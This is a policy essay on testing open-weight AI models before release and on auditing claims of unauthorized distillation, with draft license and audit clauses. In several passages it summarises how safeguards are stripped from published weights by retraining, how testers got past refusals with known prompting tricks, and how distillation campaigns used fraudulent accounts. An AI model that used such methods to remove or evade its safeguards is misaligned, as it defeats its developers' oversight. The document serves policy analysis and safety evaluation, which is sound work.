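The president can declare a national emergency and restrict many dealings with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the protection for informational materials directly limits this power.

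A president can also quickly revoke a predecessor's orders. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies, to require developers to report to the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

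## What pre-release safety tests could show about published weights

The value of a license depends on the safety test behind it, and the usual tests suit hosted models. Testers can attack the whole hosted service, including the filters and account checks around the model, and report how often it fails.

A developer's filters and monitoring don't cover copies of published weights that other people run. Refusals are trained into the weights, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have already altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Testers of an open model therefore have to find out what someone could get it to do after altering it and running it unmonitored.

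Outside testers have some experience with models that have had safeguards removed. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that works on biological threats, had access to pre-release versions of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, with the biological content filter turned off. GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version, trained not to refuse. Such tests measure what a model does without these safeguards, but not what it could do after further training, which matters much more once the weights are public.

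### The worst-case fine-tuning test

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer acts as an attacker would, retraining its own model to be as dangerous as it can make it, and then measures how dangerous the model has become. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The *Open Technical Problems* review identifies no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test before release.

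Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe what OpenAI did:

1. They chose an attacker to imitate. It was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect its own training data, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.
2. They made a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost no unsafe requests and still did about as well on general science questions.
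3. They raised its dangerous skills as far as they could. One copy got more training in biology and in using a web browser, and another practiced on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.
4. They scored the original and the retrained copies on tests of biology and hacking.
5. They compared the scores with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, human experts.

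Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" danger level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so the team used o3 as a rough ceiling. If a retrained gpt-oss was less capable than o3, it would also be below High. The policy also covers AI self-improvement, but the team left it out because gpt-oss was far below High in that area.

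In biology, the retraining worked fairly well. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the practical know-how that published papers tend to omit, but scored below o3 on the other three in-house tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in lab protocols, although the team had built training data for that skill. It was generally the strongest open model, but mostly by a small margin. It tied with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and scored slightly higher than DeepSeek on protocols. It clearly beat all the other open models only on a new troubleshooting test, built from 52 protocols that working biologists had written for it. On four further tests run by SecureBio, the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with a browser.

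The retraining hardly helped with hacking. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, got through any of the five simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and dropping promising approaches too early, which had little to do with security. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker might manage that many on a private copy of some software but would struggle to do so unnoticed on a live network.

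OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. This finding and the scores of rival open models contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### How much a pass is worth

A failed worst-case test is strong evidence that published weights could be misused, because if the developer's own staff can get the model to do competent virology, somebody else probably can too. Passing the test is weaker evidence of safety, because it shows only that one team, with one budget and the methods of that year, did not succeed.

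Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of the reasons for doubt. Their training sets were small, and the hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents had only basic tools, while other researchers have got better results by having a model divide a task among several copies of itself. Several scores had error margins of a few points either way. Most of the tests measured performance on harmless stand-ins for the steps that make an attack difficult.

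A safety test's result also depends on the attacker it assumes. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, noted that OpenAI had not asked it whether gpt-oss would be risky if used by someone with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example was a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own purposes and accidentally makes it more dangerous. A national laboratory would have even more resources.

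A pass also becomes less reliable over time, because people will keep retraining the published weights with methods, tools and data that didn't exist when the developer ran its test. The hacking failures, for example, might not last, since better software around a model can fix poor time management without changing the weights. An agency could allow for this by requiring a model to pass by a wide margin, though nobody knows how wide a margin would cover two years of progress.

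The test is still useful despite these limits. OpenAI used its best training methods and a large budget to try to make gpt-oss dangerous, which is much more than most criminals could do. Other developers had published tables of refusal rates, which are easier to produce but describe a version of the model that an attacker has no reason to use.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers would pass safety tests more easily if they could build safeguards that survive retraining. Most current safeguards don't, because safety training usually teaches a model to withhold knowledge without removing it. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken them.

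O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the knowledge out of models from the start. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model, and for the others they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A simple program flagged any document that contained two or more terms from a list. In a gentler variant, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. The term list alone removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

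The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on a standard test of weapons-related biology. On the version hardest to answer by guessing, they scored no better than chance. They still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of retraining (a step is one small adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times the retraining that earlier safeguards had withstood.

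The paper's longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, that is about $100, and anyone who can afford that can afford to run more steps. The paper argues that the real obstacle is getting good data. The research dataset and test it used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That would probably stop a lone amateur, but it would not stop a government with its own weapons scientists, which would also need the model less.

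The method has other limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for instance by connecting it to a search engine. Another safeguard reduced this weakness, but none of the defenses survived when the team combined retraining with supplied documents.
- The models were small and not competitive with other open models of their size. gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times larger, and nobody has shown that the result holds at that scale.
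- The tests were multiple-choice questions about harmless related facts, not real laboratory tasks.
- Filtering seems to work for specialized knowledge but not for behavior. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it.

OpenAI's experience shows that partly filtering training data does little to limit a model's abilities. OpenAI cut several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss by about half, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the cut. Filtering may be poorly suited to hacking altogether, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

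Work published in 2026 gives little reason to trust developers' own claims about how well their safeguards resist tampering. The *Open Technical Problems* review found that teams who invent safeguards for finished models often report resistance to hostile retraining on thousands of examples or more, but when outsiders attack the same safeguards, the best survive only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (2026), which is presented as the first common benchmark for tamper resistance, tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models. The paper describes "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" because each earlier project chose its own attacks and measures of success.

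A licensing law could avoid this argument by giving no credit for safeguards themselves. The retrained model will score low and pass if filtering works, and will score high if it doesn't, provided the testers let it use a search engine and give it documents.

### What CAISI has measured

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has tested three leading Chinese open-weight models this year: DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), GLM-5.2 (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026) and, jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

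| Model | What the evaluators tested | Position against US models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (report of May 1) | Nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics | About 8 months behind | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 (report dated July 8) | Nine benchmarks in four of those fields, plus safeguards and resistance to hijacking | Overall level of a US model released six months earlier; in hacking, four months earlier | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests but no exploit-writing tasks; answered more sensitive biology questions than US models |
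| Kimi K3 (July 23, updated August 12) | Hacking only | "Significantly below" the newest US models; no figure in months | Did not prevent attempts at offensive hacking |

CAISI estimates how many months Chinese models trail American ones with a method first used for school exams. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and treats the chance of success as depending only on the gap between them. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. To convert scores into months, CAISI finds when American models passed the Chinese model's level. DeepSeek's closest match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

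DeepSeek's own report had put the gap at about two months. Its estimate differs from CAISI's largely because of the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on, a set of private reasoning puzzles and a programming test that CAISI wrote itself. On the programming test, DeepSeek scored 44 percent, against 60 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model that DeepSeek's figures suggested it had matched. Similarly, Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between two later Anthropic models in coding, but CAISI found it well below Opus 4.6 on the private programming test. These developers were promoting their models, so their figures ran high. A developer trying to avoid a license requirement would want low figures, and could produce them just as easily by choosing the tests.

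GLM-5.2 complied with few of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on a web browser's code without stating a bad purpose. CAISI warns that these results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompting and tested no version with the built-in safeguards removed. The refusal rates are useful to a company that wants to put GLM-5.2 in a customer-service tool, but they are of very little use to a licensing official.

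Kimi K3 did best of the three at hacking. The two institutes tested it on a simulated corporate network, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders or alarms. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. In August 2025, OpenAI could not get any model it tried through its own simulated networks without hints, but those networks differ from the institutes', so the comparison is loose. K3 failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

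The K3 evaluation is also the closest thing so far to a government test of an open model before release. For GLM-5.2, CAISI had downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face. Moonshot AI first offered K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The institutes published their first findings four days before that date. The hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of hacking tests, and they could not have retrained the model without its weights. Under a US license the agency would have the weights and could test more thoroughly, though a foreign developer might decline to hand them over.

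### Marginal risk

Marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already public, counted for more with gpt-oss than in OpenAI's earlier releases, according to Wallace and colleagues. Turned into a rule, it could look like this:

*Release is allowed if S ≤ B + M*

Here S is the retrained model's score on a test of dangerous skills, B is the score of the best open model already public, and M is a margin the law sets.

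Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that the best open model scores 52 and the margin is 3, so the limit is 55. An American lab submits a model that scores 58 after retraining, and the agency refuses it. Three weeks later a Chinese lab publishes a model that scores 57. The limit rises to 60, so when the American lab resubmits the same file, the agency has to approve it.

The American model is the same in both cases, but refusing the license does much less good in the second, where it would keep one point of dangerous skill out of public hands instead of six. The rule should work this way, though it makes the agency's decisions depend partly on what foreign developers release. A refused lab would also have a strong reason to resubmit after each strong release abroad, so the agency would need a quick way to update old results.

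Such jumps are common. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, and within nine months had said the same, or nearly the same, about DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. K3 then overtook GLM-5.2 at hacking, scoring 32 percent to GLM-5.2's 24 percent on the exploit-writing benchmark in the joint assessment. With a margin of 3 points, an American model that scored 30 percent would have failed in mid-July and passed as soon as K3's weights were public.

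A margin that small is also hard to separate from measurement error. CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 gave it 21.4 percent on the same benchmark, 2.6 points below the figure in the joint assessment. The test set-ups may have been different, but the two official figures, published within about a week of each other, differed by nearly the whole margin.

It matters just as much whether the agency also retrains the older model. OpenAI compared a retrained gpt-oss with rivals it had not retrained, and said this understated how dangerous the rivals could become. In the earlier example, the American model scored 58. If the older open model scores 52 as published but 59 after the same retraining, the new model adds no danger and the refusal was a mistake. Retraining the comparison model costs money, but the agency would have to do it only once for each new leading open model.

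Used alone, the rule could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss beat DeepSeek with a browser by 3 to 5 points, so it might have failed a 3-point margin even though OpenAI had found it well short of High. A dangerous model could pass because small permitted increases add up, so Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute danger as well.

Combining the two measures would fix this. The agency should approve any model below a fixed danger level, however far ahead of its rivals it is. Above that level, a developer should have to show that people can already download something about as dangerous.

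### What a license clause could require

The following clause is invented for illustration and does not come from any bill. It assumes that a computing threshold determines who must take the test and a capability threshold determines who needs permission.

Under the draft rule, a developer that intends to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations would first have to give CAISI the weights, a copy it has retrained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and the records of that retraining. CAISI, or a laboratory it chooses and pays, would test both copies with refusals removed and with search and software tools available. The tester would also retrain the model itself, within a budget that CAISI sets each year. CAISI would have to decide within 30 days of a complete submission, and a federal judge could extend this once by up to 15 days. If CAISI missed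 the deadline, the developer could publish. CAISI would refuse permission only if a retrained copy scored above the danger level in either field and also outscored the best public open-weight model, retrained in the same way, by more than the test's measured error. A model approved because it is close to the best public model would not raise the baseline for later applicants. CAISI would have to give the developer the scores behind a refusal and ask a federal court to confirm the refusal within 14 days.

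Paragraph (5) prevents American releases from raising the baseline step by step. Otherwise, each developer could use the full allowance for measurement error and so set a higher baseline for the next. Under the paragraph, approved models can exceed the baseline by at most one allowance, and only releases from outside the system can move it.

The clause splits the testing because neither side could do it well alone. The developer knows its model best and has the most computing power, but it has an incentive to pass. CAISI wants an accurate result, but its budget is $10 million a year, and the attacker OpenAI imagined could have spent a tenth of that or more on a single model. CAISI's own retraining is therefore mainly a check on the developer's. If CAISI's engineers spend much less and still produce a more dangerous model, the developer did not make a serious attempt, and the law could treat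 its submission as incomplete.

Thirty days matches the longest access period in the June executive order, but it's a guess at how long the work will take. SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5 and couldn't determine how well the model did on practical tasks. Requiring the developer to do its own retraining before the thirty days begin saves most of the time needed.

The danger level is the hardest part to write. OpenAI's definition of High depends on whether a novice gets meaningful help, and no benchmark score translates directly into that. For hacking, the level could be more concrete, such as finishing the 32-step network attack in at least half of all attempts. K3, which succeeded in one attempt out of ten, would be below that level, and the two strongest closed models, which succeeded in six and seven, would be above it.

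Ten attempts are too few to support that decision. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about 17 percent of the time. With 40 attempts, the chance of seeing a success rate of 30 percent or less falls below 1 percent. In biology, the equivalent test would compare novices doing harmless laboratory work with and without the model's help, which takes months. An agency with a 30-day deadline would have to rely on written tests and set the danger level low enough to allow for what they miss.

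## What an audit could show about training on another model's outputs

A distillation audit checks whether a developer trained its model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. A safety test doesn't show this, because it measures what the model can do. Since the spring, US officials have accused Chinese developers of open-weight models of training their models this way. Congress could make passing such an audit a condition of publishing weights, but that would be fair only if auditors were usually right.

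### Why developers distill

A lab that wants its model to program better can pay engineers for worked solutions, or it can collect them from a stronger model for a few cents each. The stronger model can also produce other kinds of training data. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a marking scheme, which produces scores that a developer can use to train its own model. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

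Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones for customers. Whether a lab may distill another company's model depends on the owner's terms. DeepSeek lets anyone distill its open-weight model R1. Companies that sell closed models usually forbid customers to use the models' answers to build competing models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese lab breaks its rules just by having a Claude account, even if it never trains on Claude's answers.

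Those rules are user terms, and breaking them is mainly a breach of contract. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes distillation as "not illegal" and common in other countries. US officials argue that covert distillation on an industrial scale can amount to theft of intellectual property, but that case is hard to make. American copyright law protects the work of human authors, so a chatbot's answers are a weak basis for a copyright claim, and a company would struggle to argue that answers it sells to any paying customer are trade secrets. Opening accounts under false names is easier to challenge in court, whatever the lab did with the answers.

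### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation on February 23, 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or 1 percent, to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a lab "with high confidence", using internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

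These details are specific enough to be credible, but Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the logs, so outsiders have to trust a competitor's account. None of the three labs had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI told a House committee the same month that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models (Defense One, 2026).

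On April 23, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns (PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026)). The memo named no company. Kratsios also argued that distillation lets foreign developers remove security protections, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. China's embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, saying Beijing takes intellectual property seriously (TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*). An article from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memo as a sign of American "unease over China's AI advances", especially its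 open-source models.

In July, six days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Kratsios, of the White House, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop K3 and had built an internal platform for the purpose. He published no evidence, and Moonshot had not replied when *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported the charge. Some industry experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. Fable had also returned from its export-control shutdown only about two weeks before K3's debut. Two weeks is long enough to collect answers and do some late fine-tuning, but much too short to explain the whole model.

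On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. It named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, and listed which American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. That is a much stronger claim than that the campaigns took place. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the public disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

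The Reuters investigation is the best evidence that doesn't come from an accuser. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. The records describe researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, and companies selling software to automate the work. They show that the practice is widespread and that many Chinese organizations write about it openly, but they don't establish what any of the six companies did with a particular account. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing specific.

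### The threat of sanctions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the news about K3 by saying that "open source is not open season on American IP". On July 23 he wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

By mid-November the government had not carried out the threat. US officials had "stopped short" of punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. Reuters also found an Alibaba model running on a US government website, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

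On November 23, Commerce added an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions of Singapore, to the Entity List (The Business Times, *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*). Commerce cited a risk that Apex and six other companies would divert advanced chips, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*). Alibaba called the listing "erroneous". The listing was a chip-control measure and did not punish distillation.

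Lack of proof probably did not hold the administration back, because Commerce can list a foreign company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens national security, a much lower standard than a court would apply. The Hindustan Times article suggests a political reason, since officials were looking for ways to discourage Chinese models without angering American industry or Beijing. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced on April 22, would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The public list would need a better method of proof than the government has shown so far.

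### Account logs

An auditor could begin with the records of the company whose model was copied. These show who opened an account, who paid for it, where the requests came from, and what the model answered. They are the best evidence for connecting a particular lab to particular answers.

Logs can show that a lab collected answers, but not what it did with them. Labs routinely test their rivals' models, and a lab that ran 30 benchmarks of 1,000 questions five times each would generate 150,000 exchanges, the total alleged for DeepSeek. Anthropic's description of the requests makes testing a less likely explanation, because grading schemes and requests for step-by-step reasoning look like training material. An auditor who could read the logs could settle whether the exchanges were testing. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are much harder to explain that way.

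The company that supplies the logs stands to gain from the audit's result and could leave out requests that look innocent. The logs also contain other customers' private prompts. An independent auditor would therefore need access to the original system and the power to choose the sample.

*Poster* (2026) proposes a way to connect a company's logs to the training of a model suspected of copying its own. The company gives the auditor questions that the suspect model's developer submitted, along with the answers the developer received. The auditor then runs a test on both models and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the developer had trained its model independently. A model usually predicts text it was trained on better than similar text it has never seen, and such tests are based on that difference. The test is easier to run on open-weight models because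 the auditor can read their next-word probabilities directly.

An auditor could improve this design by adding answers that the teacher model generated but never sent to anyone. If the suspect model predicts the answers its developer bought much better than the unsent ones, it was very probably trained on the purchased answers.

### Training records

The accused developer's files could show directly whether it trained on another model's outputs. They would include the training datasets, the programs that assembled them, the bills from other AI companies, and the messages in which staff discussed where to get data. The documents Reuters reviewed show how explicit such records can be.

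An auditor checking for distillation could compare a developer's list of datasets with the files its computers read during training, much as a tax auditor compares a company's books with its bank statements. An unexplained dataset of several billion words would be hard to overlook, but the developer could give the auditor an incomplete set of files. The records are therefore most convincing when they count against the developer, or when an outside source, such as logs from the company whose model was copied, confirms them.

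The records would also reveal the developer's mix of training data, which is among its most valuable secrets. Because the company that complained is usually a competitor, the auditor would have to report a conclusion to it without sharing the files.

### Testing the models

Researchers have also tried to find signs of copying in the models themselves. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test that needs nothing more than the ability to send prompts to a model and read its answers. It works as follows:

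1. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect, to its possible parents, and to a set of unrelated "control" models. The prompts avoid phrases such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would finish in the same way.
2. For each prompt, the tester records the first token that each model produces. It then calculates how often each of the other models agrees with the suspect.
3. If the model that agrees most often is a control, the test ends without a finding.
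4. If it is a possible parent, the tester checks whether its lead over every other model is larger than chance would explain.
5. Each extra comparison adds another opportunity for a fluke, so the tester uses stricter thresholds to keep the overall risk of one at 5 percent.

In an invented example, a suspect model agrees with a possible parent on 43 percent of prompts and with the closest control on 40 percent. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9 percent of the time, so the tester does not report a match. With 3,000 prompts, chance would produce it less than 1 percent of the time, so the tester reports a match.

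Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of models from Hugging Face, more than 600 in all. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the matches the method reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. With more prompts, it found more derived models but also reported more false matches, because it began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models. With only four controls, the share of reported matches that were correct fell to 55 percent in one collection and below 10 percent in the other.

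These error rates are for detecting models made by customizing another model's weights, not for detecting distillation. Such a test would help Meta find a company that had renamed a modified Llama. A distilled student starts with its own weights and learns only from the teacher's answers, so it resembles the teacher less. The tested models were also small, with at most 4 billion weights, and the researchers assumed that their makers weren't trying to defeat the test.

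Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tested for distillation itself. They found that it was very hard to identify a teacher by looking at the student alone, but much easier when they compared the student with an earlier version of the same model. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how predictable each answer is to the student and to the earlier version. The score for each teacher is

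*score = (earlier version's surprise) − (student's surprise)*

where surprise is the average amount by which a model fails to predict each token of the answer. Suppose the student's surprise at Claude's answers is 1.2 and the earlier version's was 1.5, while for GPT's answers the figures are 1.0 and 1.05. The student finds GPT's answers more predictable, which might suggest that GPT was the teacher. But GPT's answers were always easy to predict, and its score is only 0.05. Claude's score is 0.3, because the student became much better at predicting Claude between the two versions.

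In controlled experiments, Rawat and colleagues distilled small models from known teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. The test chose among four candidate teachers, so a random guess would be right 25 percent of the time. Predictability alone picked the right teacher for 29 percent of one teacher's students and for none of the other two teachers' students. The comparison with an earlier version picked the right teacher every time.

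An audit would have to decide whether a model was trained on another model's outputs at all, which is harder than identifying the other model, known as the teacher. Rawat and colleagues call a model distilled only if the best-matching candidate teacher leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin on two separate sets of prompts. They studied the simplest case, in which one teacher supplies all the answers at the last stage of training, and they acknowledge that real developers may use several teachers at several stages. (One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.) When they applied the method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek R1, whose terms allow distillation, so even a correct finding of distillation doesn't show that anyone broke a rule.

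The method also needs a suitable earlier version of the audited model. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) warns that such a version may not be available, and that one that had already learned from the teacher can hide the effect. It proposes a test that uses only the models' current answers and can return an inconclusive result instead of naming a teacher. An audit law should allow inconclusive results, because an auditor who must answer yes or no will sometimes have to guess.

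AI companies could prepare evidence of copying in advance by giving their models' answers a faint statistical pattern, known as a watermark or fingerprint, that another model would pick up if trained on them. The company that planted the pattern can then test a suspect model for it. Researchers have checked whether some of these tests wrongly flag models. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) ran 100 trials on models trained on unmarked answers, and *Watermark Basins* (2026) compared its predicted error rates with results on clean models.

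Testing an audit on a few clean models, meaning ones not trained on the other model's outputs, is weak evidence that it rarely makes false accusations. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) reports a test that flagged none of ten clean models, but by the paper's own analysis this shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate of false accusations is below about 26 percent. By the same arithmetic, a test would have to clear 59 clean models in a row to show that the rate is below 5 percent. The paper also reports results for 100 secret keys, each of which sets a different pattern. Nearly all of them flagged no clean models, but one flagged 18 of 30. A company normally uses one particular key, so a low average rate across all keys would not protect a developer who was tested with a bad one.

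### Model-written text on the web

Developers train models on text from the public web, where people have been posting chatbot answers since 2022. A lab can therefore train on text from ChatGPT or Claude without opening an account or breaking any agreement. A model's output may identify it as another company's product only because its training data included many published conversations with that product.

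A training set may contain more stray chatbot text than the amounts in the accusations. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported produced 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. If chatbots wrote half a percent of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 75 billion. The 2,000 tokens and the half percent are guesses, and carefully chosen answers used in the last stage of training shape a model far more than the same amount of stray text. But a test that looks only for a general resemblance to Claude could find one in a model whose developer never deliberately trained it on Claude's outputs.

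Model-written text also makes the tests hard to check, because researchers need models that certainly learned nothing from the suspected teacher. Rawat and colleagues call the lineages of modern models "heavily entangled". In some of their controlled experiments, they paired models from different American companies, where legal constraints limit copying. But most of the pairs in these experiments included one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and they acknowledge that earlier distillation is harder to rule out there. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that independent developers who train on similar data can end up with similar models.

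Comparing two versions of a model removes part of this problem, because any resemblance caused by web text that both versions were trained on cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the developer trained the newer version from scratch on a later copy of the web, which contains more chatbot text. The best safeguard is to test the exact answers in the copied company's logs, since a model that had only absorbed Claude's style from the web should not match those answers more closely than Claude's unpublished ones.

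### How often a flag would be right

The chance that a flagged model was distilled depends on how common distillation is among the models an agency tests. Suppose an agency audits 50 models with a test that catches 90 percent of distilled models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | 10 of the 50 were distilled | 2 of the 50 were distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled models flagged | 9 | 1.8 |
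| Other models flagged | 2 | 2.4 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 43% |

The audit is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second, most of the developers it flags are innocent, because there are so many more innocent developers to flag by mistake. Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth, which is a good reason not to test every model that a developer wants to publish. If an agency tested only models already under suspicion, its situation would be more like the first column.

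Published success rates can mislead for the same reason. In the larger of Nikolić and colleagues' two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others. With 2,000 prompts, the test found 77 percent of them, about 295, and 92 percent of its reported matches were correct, which implies about 26 mistakes. If all the mistakes fell on the 148 other models, the test wrongly flagged about 17 percent of them. Some mistakes were probably derived models matched to the wrong parent, so the true figure may be lower. In a group where only a few models were derived, a much smaller share of the test's matches would be correct.

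A second piece of evidence makes a large difference if it is independent. In the second column, a flagged model has a 43 percent chance of having been distilled. If another kind of evidence, just as accurate, also points to distillation, the chance rises to about 93 percent. A second statistical test wouldn't have the same effect, because the same web text could cause a false result in both. Account logs and training records go wrong for different reasons than statistical tests do, so an auditor should look for agreement between a test and one of those records.

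### A draft audit clause

The following clause is invented for illustration and comes from no bill. It would sit alongside the safety test for open-weight releases.

1. **Records.** A developer that plans to publish a model's weights must keep, for five years, a list of its training datasets and where it got them. If it knows that a dataset contains another company's model outputs, it must record which model wrote them, roughly how many tokens it used, and what permission it had. It must also keep its bills from other AI companies.
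2. **Inspection.** An audit may begin only after a company files a sworn complaint and gives the auditor direct access to its logs. CAISI chooses the auditor, who must not have worked for either company in the past three years, and pays for the audit. Neither company may see the other's confidential files.
3. **Standard of proof.** The auditor may find unauthorized distillation only on clear and convincing evidence. The evidence must include account logs or training records, and a statistical test alone is never enough. An auditor may use a statistical test only if it has cleared at least 59 models known to be undistilled without a false accusation. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor must say so.
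4. **Consequence.** A developer found to have distilled without permission must put its model through the full safety test, even if the model is below the computing threshold. The finding is not by itself a reason to refuse publication.
5. **Appeal.** The developer's lawyers may see all the evidence under a confidentiality order and have 21 days to answer it. The developer may then ask a federal court to decide the question afresh, and CAISI may not publish the finding until the court has ruled or the time to appeal has passed.

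"Clear and convincing" is a standard of proof in American courts, above "more likely than not" and below "beyond reasonable doubt". The 43 percent chance in the example meets none of these standards. An 82 percent chance might be high enough, but it depends on a guess about how many models were distilled, so the clause also requires logs or records.

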